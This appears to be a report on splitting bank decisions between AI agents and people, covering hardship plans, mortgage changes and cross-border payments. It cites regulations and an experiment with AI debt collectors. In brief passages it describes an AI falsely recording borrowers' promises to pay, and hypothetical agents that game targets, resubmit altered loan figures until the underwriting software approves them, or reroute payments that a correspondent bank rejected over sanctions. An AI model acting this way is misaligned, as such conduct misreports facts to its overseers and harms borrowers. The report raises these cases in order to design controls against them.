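An agent can reasonably offer a borrower in difficulty a standard temporary plan, which the borrower is free to accept or decline. A person should make the decision if the bank would permanently give up money, if the borrower seems vulnerable, disputes the debt or has had help before, or if the bank is about to refuse help. Existing rules fit this division fairly well. The best experiments on AI debt collectors suggest that people should take over early, but those experiments tested calls asking for payment, which is different from negotiating new terms.

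### Five concessions and what they cost

Banks have five main ways to help a borrower who can't pay as agreed. A payment pause lets the borrower stop paying for a few months, though interest usually keeps running. A longer term spreads the debt over more payments, and a lower rate reduces the interest. Capitalising arrears means adding the missed payments to the balance, so the borrower is no longer behind. A partial write-off cancels some of the debt.

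Each of these affects what the borrower pays, how much the bank can expect to recover, and how the bank must classify the loan in its books. The classification affects the provision, the money a bank sets aside for expected losses.

Suppose a delivery driver has three years left on a loan at 15% interest. He owes $12,000, including two missed payments that the bank has added to the balance. He has hurt his back and expects to work full hours again in four months. The table shows his choices, with totals rounded to the nearest $10. The last column gives the value today of all his payments, discounted at the loan's original rate and assuming he makes them.

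| Concession | Monthly payment | Total he pays | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears capitalised, nothing else | $416 for 3 years | $14,980 | $12,000 |
| Four-month pause as well | Nothing, then $437 for 3 years | $15,740 | $12,000 |
| Term doubled to six years | $254 for 6 years | $18,270 | $12,000 |
| Rate cut to 6% | $365 for 3 years | $13,140 | $10,530 |
| $3,000 written off | $312 for 3 years | $11,230 | $9,000 |

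If the driver is right about his back, the pause suits him much better than the six-year term, which costs $2,530 more. But an agent with a target for cured arrears would probably choose the six-year term, because it brings the account up to date immediately and its $254 payment is the easiest to keep up. The driver may even be grateful. He could reduce the extra cost by paying more once he recovers, if the loan allows it, but he would have to think of doing so.

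The longer term could be right for a driver whose hours have fallen permanently, because he would never be able to pay $437 a month. The agent therefore has to find out whether the borrower's income will recover. The bank should also judge the agent by whether borrowers are still paying a year later and how much the plans cost them, since judging it by the number of accounts it clears this month would reward the wrong choice.

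Writing off part of a loan can benefit the bank as well as the borrower. Suppose half of borrowers in the driver's position default if the bank only capitalises the arrears, and the bank recovers $4,000 from each of them. The loan is then worth about $8,000. If writing off $3,000 cuts the default rate to 10%, the loan is worth $8,500. An agent could easily do this calculation, but the result depends on two default rates that the bank may know only roughly, and the bank can't reverse the write-off if those rates are wrong.

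### How a concession changes the bank's books

Under EU banking rules, a concession to a borrower who is in financial difficulty, or soon will be, counts as forbearance. The bank must label the loan as forborne and decide whether it is also non-performing, which roughly means the borrower is more than 90 days behind or unlikely to repay in full.

A concession that materially reduces what the borrower owes is a sign of default. The European Banking Authority's guidelines have put the threshold at a 1% fall in the loan's present value. Cutting the driver's rate to 6% reduces the value by about 12%. Doubling his term at the same rate leaves the value unchanged, so it doesn't cross this threshold, although the bank must still look for other signs that he is unlikely to pay. An agent that tries to keep defaults low therefore has a second reason to prefer the longer term, which costs him most.

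A forborne loan that is non-performing must generally stay in that category for at least a year and then spend at least two years on probation. The loan becomes non-performing again if, during probation, the bank grants another concession or the borrower falls more than 30 days behind.

Provisions can also rise sharply. Under the international accounting standard IFRS 9, a bank provides for the losses it expects on a healthy loan over the next 12 months. Once the risk has risen significantly, the bank must provide for the losses it expects over the loan's whole life. For the driver's loan, this might mean setting aside $1,500 instead of $200.

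The bank avoids most of these consequences if it records the change as an ordinary request from a customer who isn't in difficulty, and the new contract might look the same either way. The agent that arranged the plan shouldn't decide how the change is recorded, and neither should a manager with a target for arrears. A fixed program can flag obvious cases, such as a longer term agreed within 90 days of a missed payment, and a credit-risk officer can decide the doubtful ones.

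### What European and British lenders must do

Under the European Banking Authority's 2018 guidelines on non-performing and forborne loans, banks should assess whether a borrower can afford the new terms, and distinguish plans that can lead to repayment from those that only delay a loss. Banks where at least 5% of loans are non-performing should also keep the staff who handle troubled loans separate from those who make loans. A loan officer who approved a bad loan has a reason to extend it in the hope that it recovers. A bank that uses one agent to approve and restructure loans recreates part of this problem, since the agent's mistakes would affect both decisions.

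The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive also requires lenders to make reasonable efforts at forbearance, where appropriate, before taking enforcement action, and to consider the borrower's circumstances. Neither text requires a person to sign off on every plan, but a borrower may have a right to human intervention afterwards if the decision was fully automated.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires consumer lenders to treat borrowers in arrears with forbearance and due consideration. A lender must suspend collection if it knows, or should know, that a borrower may lack the mental capacity to deal with the debt, or if the borrower disputes the debt on grounds that may be valid.

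In its guidance, the FCA describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. These circumstances include poor health, events such as bereavement, low financial or emotional resilience, and difficulty with skills such as reading or managing money.

The words "should know" matter for a bank that uses agents. If a borrower tells an agent at 2 am that he is in a psychiatric hospital, the bank can hardly claim it didn't know because no employee read the message. It has to pass such messages to a person and stop automatic payment demands in the meantime.

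### US mortgages: deadlines, assigned staff and a second reviewer

American rules for struggling mortgage borrowers are more detailed. They apply to servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments for themselves or for the loan's owner. The main text is Regulation X, available in *Mortgage Servicing* on eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal rules.

A servicer must try to make live contact with a borrower by the 36th day after a missed payment. By the 45th day, it must send a written notice and assign staff whom the borrower can reach by telephone and who can explain the available help. Cohen's *Mortgage servicers must try to reach a borrower live* gives the example of a missed payment due on 1 January, for which the contact deadline is 6 February and the letter is due by 15 February. The regulator's official comments count a phone conversation or a meeting as live contact,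 but not a recorded message. That leaves some doubt about whether a conversation with an AI voice counts. A servicer that relies only on such calls is taking a legal risk, and it would still need people for the assigned roles.

If a borrower submits a complete application more than 37 days before a foreclosure sale (the forced sale of the home), the servicer has 30 days to assess the borrower for every available option. If it refuses to modify the loan, it must give specific reasons. A borrower who applied early enough can appeal within 14 days, and "different personnel" from those who evaluated the application must review the appeal. The servicer has 30 days to answer the appeal.

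Suppose the servicer receives a complete application on 10 March. It must decide by 9 April, the borrower can usually appeal until 23 April, and the servicer must give its final answer by 23 May at the latest. If the borrower applied before foreclosure began, the servicer generally can't start foreclosure while the appeal is pending.

An agent could prepare the first assessment in minutes, and nothing in the rule expressly requires a person to approve it. But the rule requires "different personnel" to review an appeal, and a second copy of the same agent probably wouldn't qualify. The servicer should also consider appeals when choosing who signs off on the first assessment, because an employee who approves the agent's refusal can't then hear the borrower's appeal.

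According to the eCFR, the rule doesn't require servicers to offer any particular kind of help, allows appeals only when a loan modification is refused, and exempts small servicers from most of its procedures. A borrower who is refused a payment pause may therefore get no review unless the servicer chooses to provide one.

### A simpler American rule may be coming

Regulation X generally bars a servicer from making an offer based on an incomplete application, so that it can't use a quick offer to avoid considering all the borrower's options. The servicer may still offer a short-term payment pause or repayment plan before the application is complete, but it must then tell the borrower in writing that other options may exist and that the borrower can still apply for all of them. The servicer can't start or continue a foreclosure while the borrower keeps to the terms of the pause or plan.

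During the pandemic, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer-finance regulator, also let servicers offer some permanent modifications without a complete application. The American Bankers Association asked the CFPB to keep this provision, according to its magazine, ABA Banking Journal (2025). But the CFPB had already withdrawn its 2021 pandemic rule, effective July 2025, and Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, reports that it planned to make the withdrawal final by November 2026. The CFPB argued in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, that after the pandemic the provisions complicated Regulation X without enough benefit.

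Larger changes are pending. The CFPB's *Streamlining Mortgage Servicing for Borrowers Experiencing Payment Difficulties* (2024) proposed simpler procedures and extra safeguards, including an end to the requirement for a complete application. On 9 November, Jarvis (2026) reported in *CFPB Sends Mortgage Servicing Updates To White House* that the CFPB had sent a final version to the White House. The text was still not public in mid-November. According to The Mortgage Reports' *Behind on Your Mortgage?* (2026), lawyers expected it to be much narrower than the proposal and to let servicers consider options one at a time.

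One-at-a-time review would be easy to automate. The agent could offer a pause, then a repayment plan, then a longer term, and stop as soon as the borrower agreed. But he might accept the longer term without learning that a fourth option would have saved him thousands of dollars. A servicer can prevent this by having the agent give him a single list of all the options he qualifies for, with the total cost of each, even if the law no longer requires a full review.

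### What happened when an AI called late borrowers

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied phone calls to late borrowers at a large Chinese online lender. Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of debts above 300 yuan (about $42) whose borrowers had fallen behind for a second time. People made all the calls for half of these debts, while for the other half an AI called from the second to the fifth day after the due date and people took over on the sixth.

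The researchers compared the value of what the two groups had repaid, as a share of the overdue amount:

| Days after the due date | How far the AI-first group was behind |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 percentage points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

Human callers closed most of the gap within days of taking over from the AI, but never all of it. The remaining loss is small, about 7 yuan on an overdue payment of 1,000, but it is odd that four days of AI calls still had an effect after almost a year of human ones. Borrowers whom the AI called first were also more likely to miss later payments, by 2.3 percentage points for the next one and 1.3 points for the twelfth.

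Calls from weaker human collectors didn't have the same lasting effect. Borrowers whose first call came from a new employee, or at a weekend, repaid less at first but soon caught up. Choi and colleagues think an AI call may be uniquely damaging. They can't be sure, because even the weaker human callers collected far more than the AI did, and a person as ineffective as the AI might have done similar harm.

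The lender also left nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less with the AI permanently. Comparing debts just below this limit with debts just above it gives an estimate of what happens when people never take over. The gap reached about 9 points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year. It was widest among borrowers with low credit scores, who are also the most likely to need new terms.

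Part of the problem was that the AI was 21 percentage points less likely than a person to record a promise to pay on the first call a borrower answered. Borrowers also broke their promises to it more often. And it sometimes recorded promises that borrowers hadn't made. An assistant read 100 transcripts in which the AI had recorded a promise and found one in 84 of them. A bank therefore shouldn't treat a spoken "yes" to an agent as acceptance of a new contract. It should send the terms in writing and wait for the borrower to confirm.

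### What the experiment says about handing over

The results support an early handover, since borrowers who moved to human callers on day six repaid much more than those who never moved. They don't show that day six is the best time, because the lender could have moved borrowers earlier, such as on day three. In the experiment, using only human callers from the start did slightly better than switching on day six.

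After Choi and colleagues deducted the callers' pay, the AI did about as well as people on small debts but still slightly worse on larger ones. They didn't count the cost of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers or of developing the AI. A lender might sensibly use an AI to remind someone about a $30 payment and have a person call about a $3,000 one.

The AI in the experiment couldn't lower a rate or offer a pause in payments. It asked for payment within two hours, or by the end of the day if the borrower wanted longer. When someone said he couldn't pay, it might suggest borrowing from family or friends. We can learn little from the experiment about an agent that can offer better terms, because borrowers might respond to it quite differently.

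Money collected is also a poor measure of whether a restructuring is good. Callers could put social pressure on a borrower by contacting his parents or colleagues, and human callers did this more often than the AI. In April 2022, the lender stopped such calls during the first days of a delinquency. The AI's shortfall by day four was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 points after it, so the calls probably explain some of the human advantage. Borrowers who paid because of that pressure may be no better off for having dealt with a person.

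The study also used old technology, with a recognisably synthetic voice and software that sorted replies into seven categories. Today's agents converse much better, but that may not help if borrowers mind dealing with a machine at all. Upgrades during the study, which mainly improved how well the AI understood speech, raised early collections without reducing the lasting damage.

### Agents that negotiate new terms

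There is little public evidence on how AI agents negotiate hardship plans with real borrowers. Researchers have tested language models as debt negotiators on invented debts, with software playing the debtor. These tests can show whether a model offers a plan that its instructions forbid, but not whether a family keeps paying for two years. A model that learns to raise the recovery rate may do so by pushing people into plans they can't afford.

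Lenders haven't filled this gap in the evidence. A useful account from a lender would have to include how many borrowers accepted the agent's plans, how many were still paying a year later, and how many a person would have treated differently.

The evidence is better for using software to organise the work while people talk to borrowers. Choi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Zhou (2024) in which borrowers repaid more when an algorithm, rather than collection officers, chose whom human collectors would call. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry of economics experiments, describes a trial of this kind with 7,839 borrowers. The same human team called both groups, and only the method of choosing the calls differed. A lender could similarly use an agent to find borrowers who are likely to need help and prepare their files before someone calls them.

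### Where the line could go

A bank could let its agent offer plans from a fixed menu that its credit committee has approved. The menu might include a pause of up to four months, a repayment plan that clears the arrears within six, and a longer term only if it raises the borrower's total cost by no more than, say, 10%. For the driver, the four-month pause adds about 5% to his total cost and the six-year term adds 22%, so the agent could arrange the pause but would have to send the longer term to a person. A fixed program should calculate every figure.

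These cases would go to a person:

- **Write-offs.** The bank can't undo them, and borrowers would soon exchange advice on what to tell the agent to get one.
- **Signs of vulnerability.** The driver mentions that he has stopped buying his medication to pay the bank.
- **Disputed debts.** He says his former partner forged his signature, so the first thing to settle is whether he owes the money.
- **Repeated restructurings.** He asks for a second pause within two years, which suggests that the first plan didn't work and may change the loan's classification.
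- **Refusals of help.** The agent finds no plan he can afford, or he asks for something that isn't on the menu.

Refusals need human sign-off even when the agent is usually right, because a borrower who is wrongly refused may lose their home or turn to a much worse lender. Wrongly granting a four-month pause does the borrower little harm.

Vulnerability is the hardest trigger to build because the agent has to detect it. Suppose 150 of 1,000 borrowers who contact the agent are vulnerable. If it recognises 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others, staff will receive 190 cases, of which 85 are false alarms. At 20 minutes each, the false alarms take about 28 hours, which seems acceptable. The 45 vulnerable borrowers it misses matter more. The bank should let anyone reach a person by asking, and have staff read a sample of the conversations that the agent didn't flag.

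Silence and anger should also count as signs. At the Chinese lender, about 22% of the AI's calls involved a long silence, and the software responded by reciting its closing lines, as it did when a borrower shouted. Some of those people had probably just left the phone on a table, but others may have most needed someone to call back.

With a fixed menu, borrowers may take the first plan they see when a person would have given them a better one. The written notice that Regulation X requires for short-term plans is a good model, and a bank could use it for every kind of loan. The bank could also have an experienced employee review 50 randomly chosen cases each month without seeing what the agent offered. If she would have given 15 of those borrowers a lower rate, the menu needs to change.

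### Would some borrowers rather tell a machine?

Sending too many cases to staff could leave some borrowers worse off. Many borrowers find it humiliating to tell a stranger that they have lost a job or gambled away their wages, and some avoid the bank's calls for months. An agent can arrange a payment pause at midnight, before a late fee falls due, while staff may take weeks to reach the file.

Research cited by Choi and colleagues suggests that people mind less about breaking a moral obligation when they are dealing only with a machine. Choi and colleagues use this to explain why borrowers resist an AI's demands for payment, but the same lack of embarrassment could make it easier for borrowers to admit they are in trouble, or to lie about it. A bank might therefore get both more honest accounts of hardship and more invented ones.

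This is a good argument for letting the agent have the first conversation and grant a short pause immediately, but a weaker one for letting it make the final decision. If a borrower tells an agent that her husband controls her bank account, she needs an employee who can arrange a safe way to contact her. With her agreement, the agent can pass on what she said so that she doesn't have to repeat it. She should also be able to deal with that employee in writing, because much of what people like about a machine may just be that they don't have to talk.

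A bank could test this fairly cheaply by randomly offering borrowers who miss a payment either an agent or a person as their first contact, with a quick transfer available in both cases. It could then compare how many borrowers disclose a problem, how soon they get a plan and whether they are still paying a year later.

### When the borrower is a large company

Another reason corporate workouts need people is that the creditors have to negotiate with each other. Suppose five banks have each lent $20 million to a struggling manufacturer, and all five would recover more if they gave it another two years. If four agree and the fifth refuses, the fifth may be repaid in full with cash the company still has because the other four agreed to wait. Each bank therefore has some reason to hold out, and the talks depend on threats, trust and knowing what the other side can accept.

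An agent can help prepare a restructuring by forecasting the company's cash under several plans, working out what each creditor would receive and finding the clause that lets a majority of creditors bind the rest. But it shouldn't make or accept offers, because it might reveal the lowest amount its bank would take, and one careless message could commit the bank to a loss of several million dollars. Banks normally send concessions of this size to a credit committee, and such concessions are rare enough that human review costs little compared with the money involved.

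## Which mortgage changes can an agent make alone?

An agent can reasonably clear most mortgage conditions alone, because this mainly means checking that a document is what the lender asked for. A person should decide whether to waive a condition, since that is a new credit decision. Changes to the loan's terms fall in between. US and UK mortgage rules already contain tests for some of these changes, and a lender can build those tests into an agent's limits. Borrowers in arrears also need the safeguards for restructurings.

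### Clearing a condition and waiving one

Suppose a lender approves a mortgage on condition that the buyer proves that $20,000 of her down payment is a gift from her aunt. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, lists the evidence it wants in its *Top Trending Selling FAQs*. The aunt must sign a letter that gives the amount, her contact details and her relationship to the buyer, and states that she expects no repayment. The lender must also verify that the aunt has the money or has already transferred it.

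An agent can compare the letter and the bank records with this list. The aunt may secretly expect the money back, but an underwriter probably couldn't tell that from the letter either. If the aunt sends only $17,000, the agent should leave the condition open, because the lender may have to assess the loan again.

Some conditions that look like document checks require judgement. If a self-employed buyer takes her down payment from the business that provides her income, Fannie Mae requires the lender to analyse whether the withdrawal will hurt the business. An agent can prepare that analysis, but a person should decide whether the withdrawal is acceptable.

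Waiving a condition changes the loan that the lender approved. Suppose a borrower earns $8,000 a month, and the lender approves her on condition that she first repays a car loan costing $300 a month. Without the car loan, her monthly debt payments, including the mortgage, come to $3,440, or 43% of her income. If an agent waives the condition because the paperwork is late, her payments are $3,740, or about 47% of her income, a level the lender has not approved.

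Rewriting a condition can have the same effect. Asking for one month of bank statements instead of two may seem clerical, but the missing month could show a loan she didn't mention. A lender could divide the work as follows:

| Step | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a factual condition | Match a gift letter to a bank transfer | Agent, with random checks by staff |
| Clear a condition that needs judgement | Decide whether a business can spare the down payment | Person |
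| Waive or rewrite a condition | Let the borrower keep the car loan | Person with authority over the whole loan |
| Change the loan's terms | Raise the amount or shorten the term | Agent within set limits, otherwise a person |

### When Fannie Mae wants a loan assessed again

Lenders can submit applications to Fannie Mae's automated underwriting program, Desktop Underwriter (DU). The loan that closes must match the last version the lender submitted, apart from some small differences that Fannie Mae allows.

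The main measure is the debt-to-income ratio, the share of a borrower's monthly income that goes on debt payments. Under Fannie Mae's *Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025), a lender that discovers a new debt or lower income at any time up to closing must recalculate this ratio. The maximum for a DU loan is 50%. Below that, the lender may have to resubmit the loan, and Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) gives four examples:

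| Ratio at last submission | Recalculated ratio | Resubmit? |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 40% | Yes |
| 44% | 46% | Yes |
| 46% | 48% | No |
| 46% | 50% | Yes |

These examples fit a rule that the lender resubmits if the ratio crosses 45% or rises by at least three percentage points. American Banker's *Fannie Makes Undisclosed Debts Less Troublesome for Lenders* reported a similar rule when Fannie Mae relaxed an earlier two-point limit.

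A rise from 44% to 46% matters more than one from 46% to 48% because a loan above 45% can face extra requirements. According to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2018), the company had begun to require savings from some homeowners above 45% who were refinancing to take out cash, and it changed the resubmission trigger partly for this reason. Lenders could keep using the old trigger for loans they had started in the previous version of DU. An agent therefore has to apply the rule for the particular loan, and it should get that rule from a table the lender keeps up to date.

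Fannie Mae also allows a borrower's savings to be up to 10% below the amount DU required. On a refinancing, the loan can grow by up to $500 or 1%, whichever is less, as long as the increase doesn't affect its mortgage insurance, pricing or eligibility. For example, a $100,000 loan on a $120,000 house can rise to $100,500. An agent that checked only the $500 limit would wrongly let a $108,000 loan on the same house grow without resubmission. That loan can't rise at all without resubmission, because it is already at 90% of the house's value and a larger loan would need different insurance.

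A lender doesn't need a new credit report to verify a debt it has discovered. Under Fannie Mae's *Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2022), a lender that chose to get one after the first decision had to underwrite the loan again, so an agent that ordered a new report on every file, just to be careful, would create a lot of work.

A lender re-underwrites a DU loan by resubmitting it to the software. Fannie Mae's trigger therefore determines when the lender must repeat the assessment, but doesn't require a person to make the new decision. A cautious lender could let its agent accept changes within the tolerances and send a human underwriter every loan that needs resubmission.

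### Changes that restart the wait before closing

A separate American rule requires the lender to provide a closing disclosure, a form listing the loan's final terms and costs, at least three business days before closing so that borrowers have time to read it. Some later changes require a corrected form and a new three-day wait. The wait restarts if the annual percentage rate, which combines interest and certain fees, moves outside the permitted tolerance. It also restarts if the type of loan changes, such as from a fixed to an adjustable rate, or if the lender adds a penalty for early repayment.

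An agent should run both checks after every change, because the two American rules cover different problems. A borrower who loses some of her income may need a new assessment, but the wait doesn't restart because the cost of her loan hasn't changed. A switch to an adjustable rate restarts the wait even if she can easily afford the payments.

A fixed program can determine whether a new wait applies. Choosing the change is harder to delegate, because an agent with a target for on-time closings might pick whichever option avoids the wait.

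### A smaller payslip three days before closing

Suppose a warehouse supervisor is due to close on a house on Friday. The lender approved her on an income of $8,000 a month. Her monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, are $3,520, or 44% of that income. On Tuesday she uploads her latest payslip, which shows a monthly income of $7,600.

The agent should first find out whether the borrower's income has really fallen, since one low payslip might only reflect a day of unpaid leave. It asks her and her employer, who confirms that he has cut her hours. In the meantime, the agent leaves the income condition open, so the loan system can't pay out.

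A fixed program then recalculates the ratio. The result depends on how far her income has fallen:

| New monthly income | Ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| $7,900 | 44.6% | Within tolerance |
| $7,600 | 46.3% | Crosses 45%, so the lender must resubmit |
| $7,000 | 50.3% | Above the 50% maximum, so the lender can't sell the loan to Fannie Mae |

The agent can prepare the resubmission with an income of $7,600, but a person should confirm that figure before the resubmission goes to DU. Otherwise the agent could submit $7,600, then add some overtime and submit $7,750, and so on until DU returned a favorable result. The lender should also record every submission, including the unsuccessful ones.

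The agent can also look for facts that help the borrower. If her employer had agreed to raise her fixed basic pay, Fannie Mae would let the lender count the increase on a house purchase, provided the employer verified it and it took effect within 60 days of the date on the loan contract.

Even if DU recommends approval at a ratio of 46.3%, an underwriter should make the decision, because DU has the supervisor's lower income but not the reason for it. She can call the employer to find out. If he cuts everyone's hours each winter and restores them in March, she might approve the loan. If he is about to close the warehouse, the ratio is almost irrelevant, because the supervisor may soon have no wages.

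The underwriter could also offer different terms. To bring the ratio back to 45%, the supervisor would have to cut her payments by $100 a month. On a 30-year mortgage at 6.5%, that means borrowing about $16,000 less, which she may not be able to find by Friday. She could instead pay off a car loan that costs her $280 a month, which would cut the ratio to 42.6% but use up savings she may need if her hours fall again.

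What the lender has to tell her depends on the decision:

- **Approved on the same terms:** She signs a final application showing $7,600. Her lower income doesn't restart the three-day wait, so she can still close on Friday.
- **Moved to an adjustable rate:** She needs a corrected disclosure and a new wait. Even if she gets the form on Wednesday, she can't close on Friday.
- **Refused:** She is entitled to the specific reasons, and an employee should be available to explain them.

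The lender should warn the borrower on Tuesday that the closing might move, because she may have booked movers or given up her apartment. The agent can send this message, but until the underwriter decides, it shouldn't tell her that the loan is safe or that she has lost it.

In this case the agent mainly saves time. If it finds the problem within minutes of the upload, the underwriter has three days to make calls and consider alternatives. If no one opens the payslip until Thursday afternoon, the underwriter may have to choose between a rushed approval and a cancelled closing.

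### What British lenders can now change more easily

The FCA relaxed several UK mortgage rules on 22 July 2025. Under its *Mortgage Rule Review* (2025), a lender no longer has to carry out a full affordability assessment before shortening a mortgage term. The lender must still consider affordability under its own lending policy and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers.

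Suppose a borrower owes £200,000 at 4.5% with 25 years left. Cutting the term to 15 years would save her about £58,000 in interest if the rate stayed the same, but raise her monthly payment from £1,112 to £1,530. If she later struggles, she can ask for the old term back, but the FCA declined to give borrowers an automatic right to it. A person should review a change like this, which raises her payment by 38%, but an agent could reasonably approve a cut that raises it by 3%.

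The FCA also made it easier for lenders to talk to customers without giving formal advice. Previously, a lender usually had to give advice if it discussed a customer's own figures, such as her monthly payment, in a conversation during a sale. The FCA counts email and instant messages as interactive dialogue, so a chat with an agent would presumably count too. An agent can now tell a customer that she would pay £1,530 a month over 15 years, but it would probably be giving advice if it added that 15 years would suit her.

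A language model can easily slip from information into advice, so the lender should regularly check transcripts. A customer who goes ahead without advice after a conversation with the model must confirm that she knows she is giving up the protection of the suitability rules. The FCA warns that this confirmation alone doesn't show that a lender has met its duties. Lenders must also consider how to identify customers who need advice or other support. A lender whose agent collects confirmations from confused customers would therefore risk breaching its duties.

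Some transactions still require advice, including equity release and loans mainly for consolidating debts, so an agent should hand these over to a qualified adviser. Staff who arrange sales without advice also need a qualification. It is unclear how this applies when an agent arranges the sale, so a lender would be wise to ask the FCA before relying on one.

The test for remortgaging is more mechanical. A new lender can use a simpler affordability assessment if its mortgage is more affordable than the customer's current one, or than a new deal available from their current lender. An agent can make this comparison, but a person should check cases where the payment is lower because the term is much longer.

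These changes are optional, so a lender can keep its full checks. More changes may follow, because the FCA's *Mortgage rule review* schedules further policy work to begin by the end of 2026 and continue through 2027.

### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require of lenders that use AI

Freddie Mac, which also buys mortgages from lenders, introduced requirements for AI on 3 March 2026. It announced them to lenders in *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) and to mortgage servicers in *Guide Bulletin 2025-17* (2025). The requirements therefore cover agents that change existing mortgages as well as agents that help approve new ones.

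Lenders must be able to show that they identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI, according to National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*. They must also monitor their systems for threats to data integrity and carry out audits. Informative Research's *IR Readiness for New Freddie Mac AI/ML Guidelines*, a supplier's summary, adds that senior managers must sign off on the lender's AI policies. Signing a policy is different from approving a loan, and one signature could cover thousands of changes that no manager sees.

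Fannie Mae followed with a two-page letter, *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), whose requirements took effect on 6 August, according to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*. A lender needs written policies for its AI and a named owner who reviews them at least once a year. It must hold its suppliers to standards at least as protective. If Fannie Mae asks, the lender must promptly disclose what AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards.

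Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* describes Freddie Mac's standards as stricter than Fannie Mae's, with specific operational controls, audit standards and a duty for lenders to indemnify Freddie Mac. That duty gives lenders a direct financial reason to control their AI agents.

Fannie Mae doesn't require a person to approve any particular kind of decision. A lender could let an agent waive conditions and still comply with the letter, if its policies covered this and the loans met all the other rules. Fannie Mae's right to demand information may be the most useful part of the letter, because Fannie Mae could compare what many lenders allow their agents to do. But the letter doesn't require lenders to publish their answers, so borrowers may not learn anything from them.

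### When small changes add up to a different loan

A lender that limits only the size of each change could end up with a loan that no person approved. Suppose an agent can shorten a British mortgage if the monthly payment rises by no more than 5%. A borrower with 25 years left asks for a one-year cut, then asks nine more times over a few months. Each cut raises her payment by 2% to 5%, so the agent approves them all. Her payment is now 38% higher, an increase that a person would have examined if she had requested it all at once. The FCA expects lenders to set up controls for customers who change their term repeatedly.

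Fannie Mae's rules avoid the simplest form of this problem because they compare the closing loan with the last version submitted to DU. If a borrower's debt-to-income ratio was 46% in that version, then rises to 48% and later to 50%, the lender must resubmit because the total increase is four points, even though each step was two. Fannie Mae's *Undisclosed Liabilities and Re-underwriting Requirements* (2010) explains that the company combined its separate tolerances for income, debt and interest rates because all three affect this ratio, so a lender can't use a separate allowance for each.

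A gap remains if the agent resubmits loans by itself, because each new submission becomes the starting point for the next comparison. Suppose an underwriter approves a borrower at 40%, and these changes follow over six weeks:

| Change | New ratio | Change since last submission | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New credit card | 42% | Up 2 points | Continues |
| Less overtime | 44% | Up 4 points | Resubmits, and DU approves |
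| Higher insurance premium | 46% | Up 2 points and crosses 45% | Resubmits, and DU approves |
| Furniture bought on credit | 48% | Up 2 points | Continues |

The agent has followed Fannie Mae's trigger every time. But the underwriter approved the loan at a debt-to-income ratio of 40%, and she may have accepted a short work history because the borrower's debts were low, a reason that no longer holds at 48%.

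The lender can prevent this by keeping an unchanged copy of the loan the underwriter approved, including the income, debts, amount, rate, term, property value, savings and conditions. After each change, a fixed program compares the current loan with that copy. If the ratio has risen by three points in total, or the agent has used more than one tolerance, the loan goes back to the underwriter. Like a cumulative limit on payments, this check catches small changes that add up to a large one. Fannie Mae once limited lenders to a single tolerance, according to its 2010 announcement.

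The underwriter should then review the whole loan, because the furniture purchase looks harmless by itself. Her approval creates a new copy for later comparisons, which the agent shouldn't be able to replace. The same method works after closing if the lender compares each new payment with the last one it assessed in full, which is £1,112 for the British borrower.

These comparisons will send more loans to underwriters, some shortly before closing. Running the check after every change helps avoid late referrals. In the example, it would flag the loan when the borrower's overtime fell, weeks before she was due to collect the keys.

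## When may an agent hold or release a cross-border payment?

An agent can reasonably choose a payment's route, fill in missing details from verified records and place a short hold without asking anyone. A person should decide most releases, because the bank may never recover money sent to a thief or to someone under sanctions. For instant payments, people have to approve the rules in advance instead of each payment, because a bank may have only ten seconds to complete the transfer.

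### Four tasks and what mistakes cost

An agent that handles the Leeds importer's $80,000 payment to Vietnam could do four different jobs:

| Task | Example of a mistake | Likely cost | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a route | Picks a slow chain of banks | Extra fees and a few days' delay | Only before the payment leaves |
| Repair missing data | Enters the wrong address | Another bank rejects the payment or misses a sanctions match | Usually, if someone notices before the money moves |
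| Hold the payment | Stops a genuine payment | Late fees or a missed deadline | It can lift the hold, but the deadline has gone |
| Release the payment | Sends the money to a thief | Up to the whole $80,000 | Often not |

Letting an agent choose a payment's route is mostly safe. Suppose one route costs $30 and takes a day, while another costs $15 and takes four days. An agent that minimises fees would choose the second, even if the importer would then miss a supplier's 2% discount, worth $1,600, for paying by tomorrow. The importer can prevent this by entering a deadline with the payment.

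Letting an agent route a payment becomes much riskier after another bank has refused it. If a correspondent bank in New York rejects the payment over a possible sanctions match, an agent whose goal is to deliver the money may try a bank elsewhere. The sending bank would then appear to be evading sanctions, even though no employee had decided to. After such a rejection, the payment system should lock the payment until a person has reviewed it.

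An agent's repairs to payment data also need limits. In 2025, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, revised its Recommendation 16, which covers the information that should travel with a payment. Banks along the route use details about the payer and payee for their own checks, so a wrong detail can do more harm than a missing one. A language model can easily make up a plausible address in Hanoi, and the next bank may then check the wrong company and find nothing.

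If a payment is missing a detail, the agent should copy it from a verified record or ask the importer for it. The agent shouldn't delete anything. Removing a ship's name that keeps setting off alerts might get the payment through, but it would hide information the other banks are looking for. After any repair, the system should run all its checks again.

### Why a release is usually the worse mistake

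Suppose a wrong release costs $3,500 on average, after the bank has recovered what it can, and a wrong hold costs $40. On average, the bank then loses less if it keeps holding any payment with more than about a 1.1% chance of fraud. Near that threshold, almost 99 of every 100 payments it holds are genuine, but releasing the one fraudulent payment would cost nearly as much as delaying all the genuine ones.

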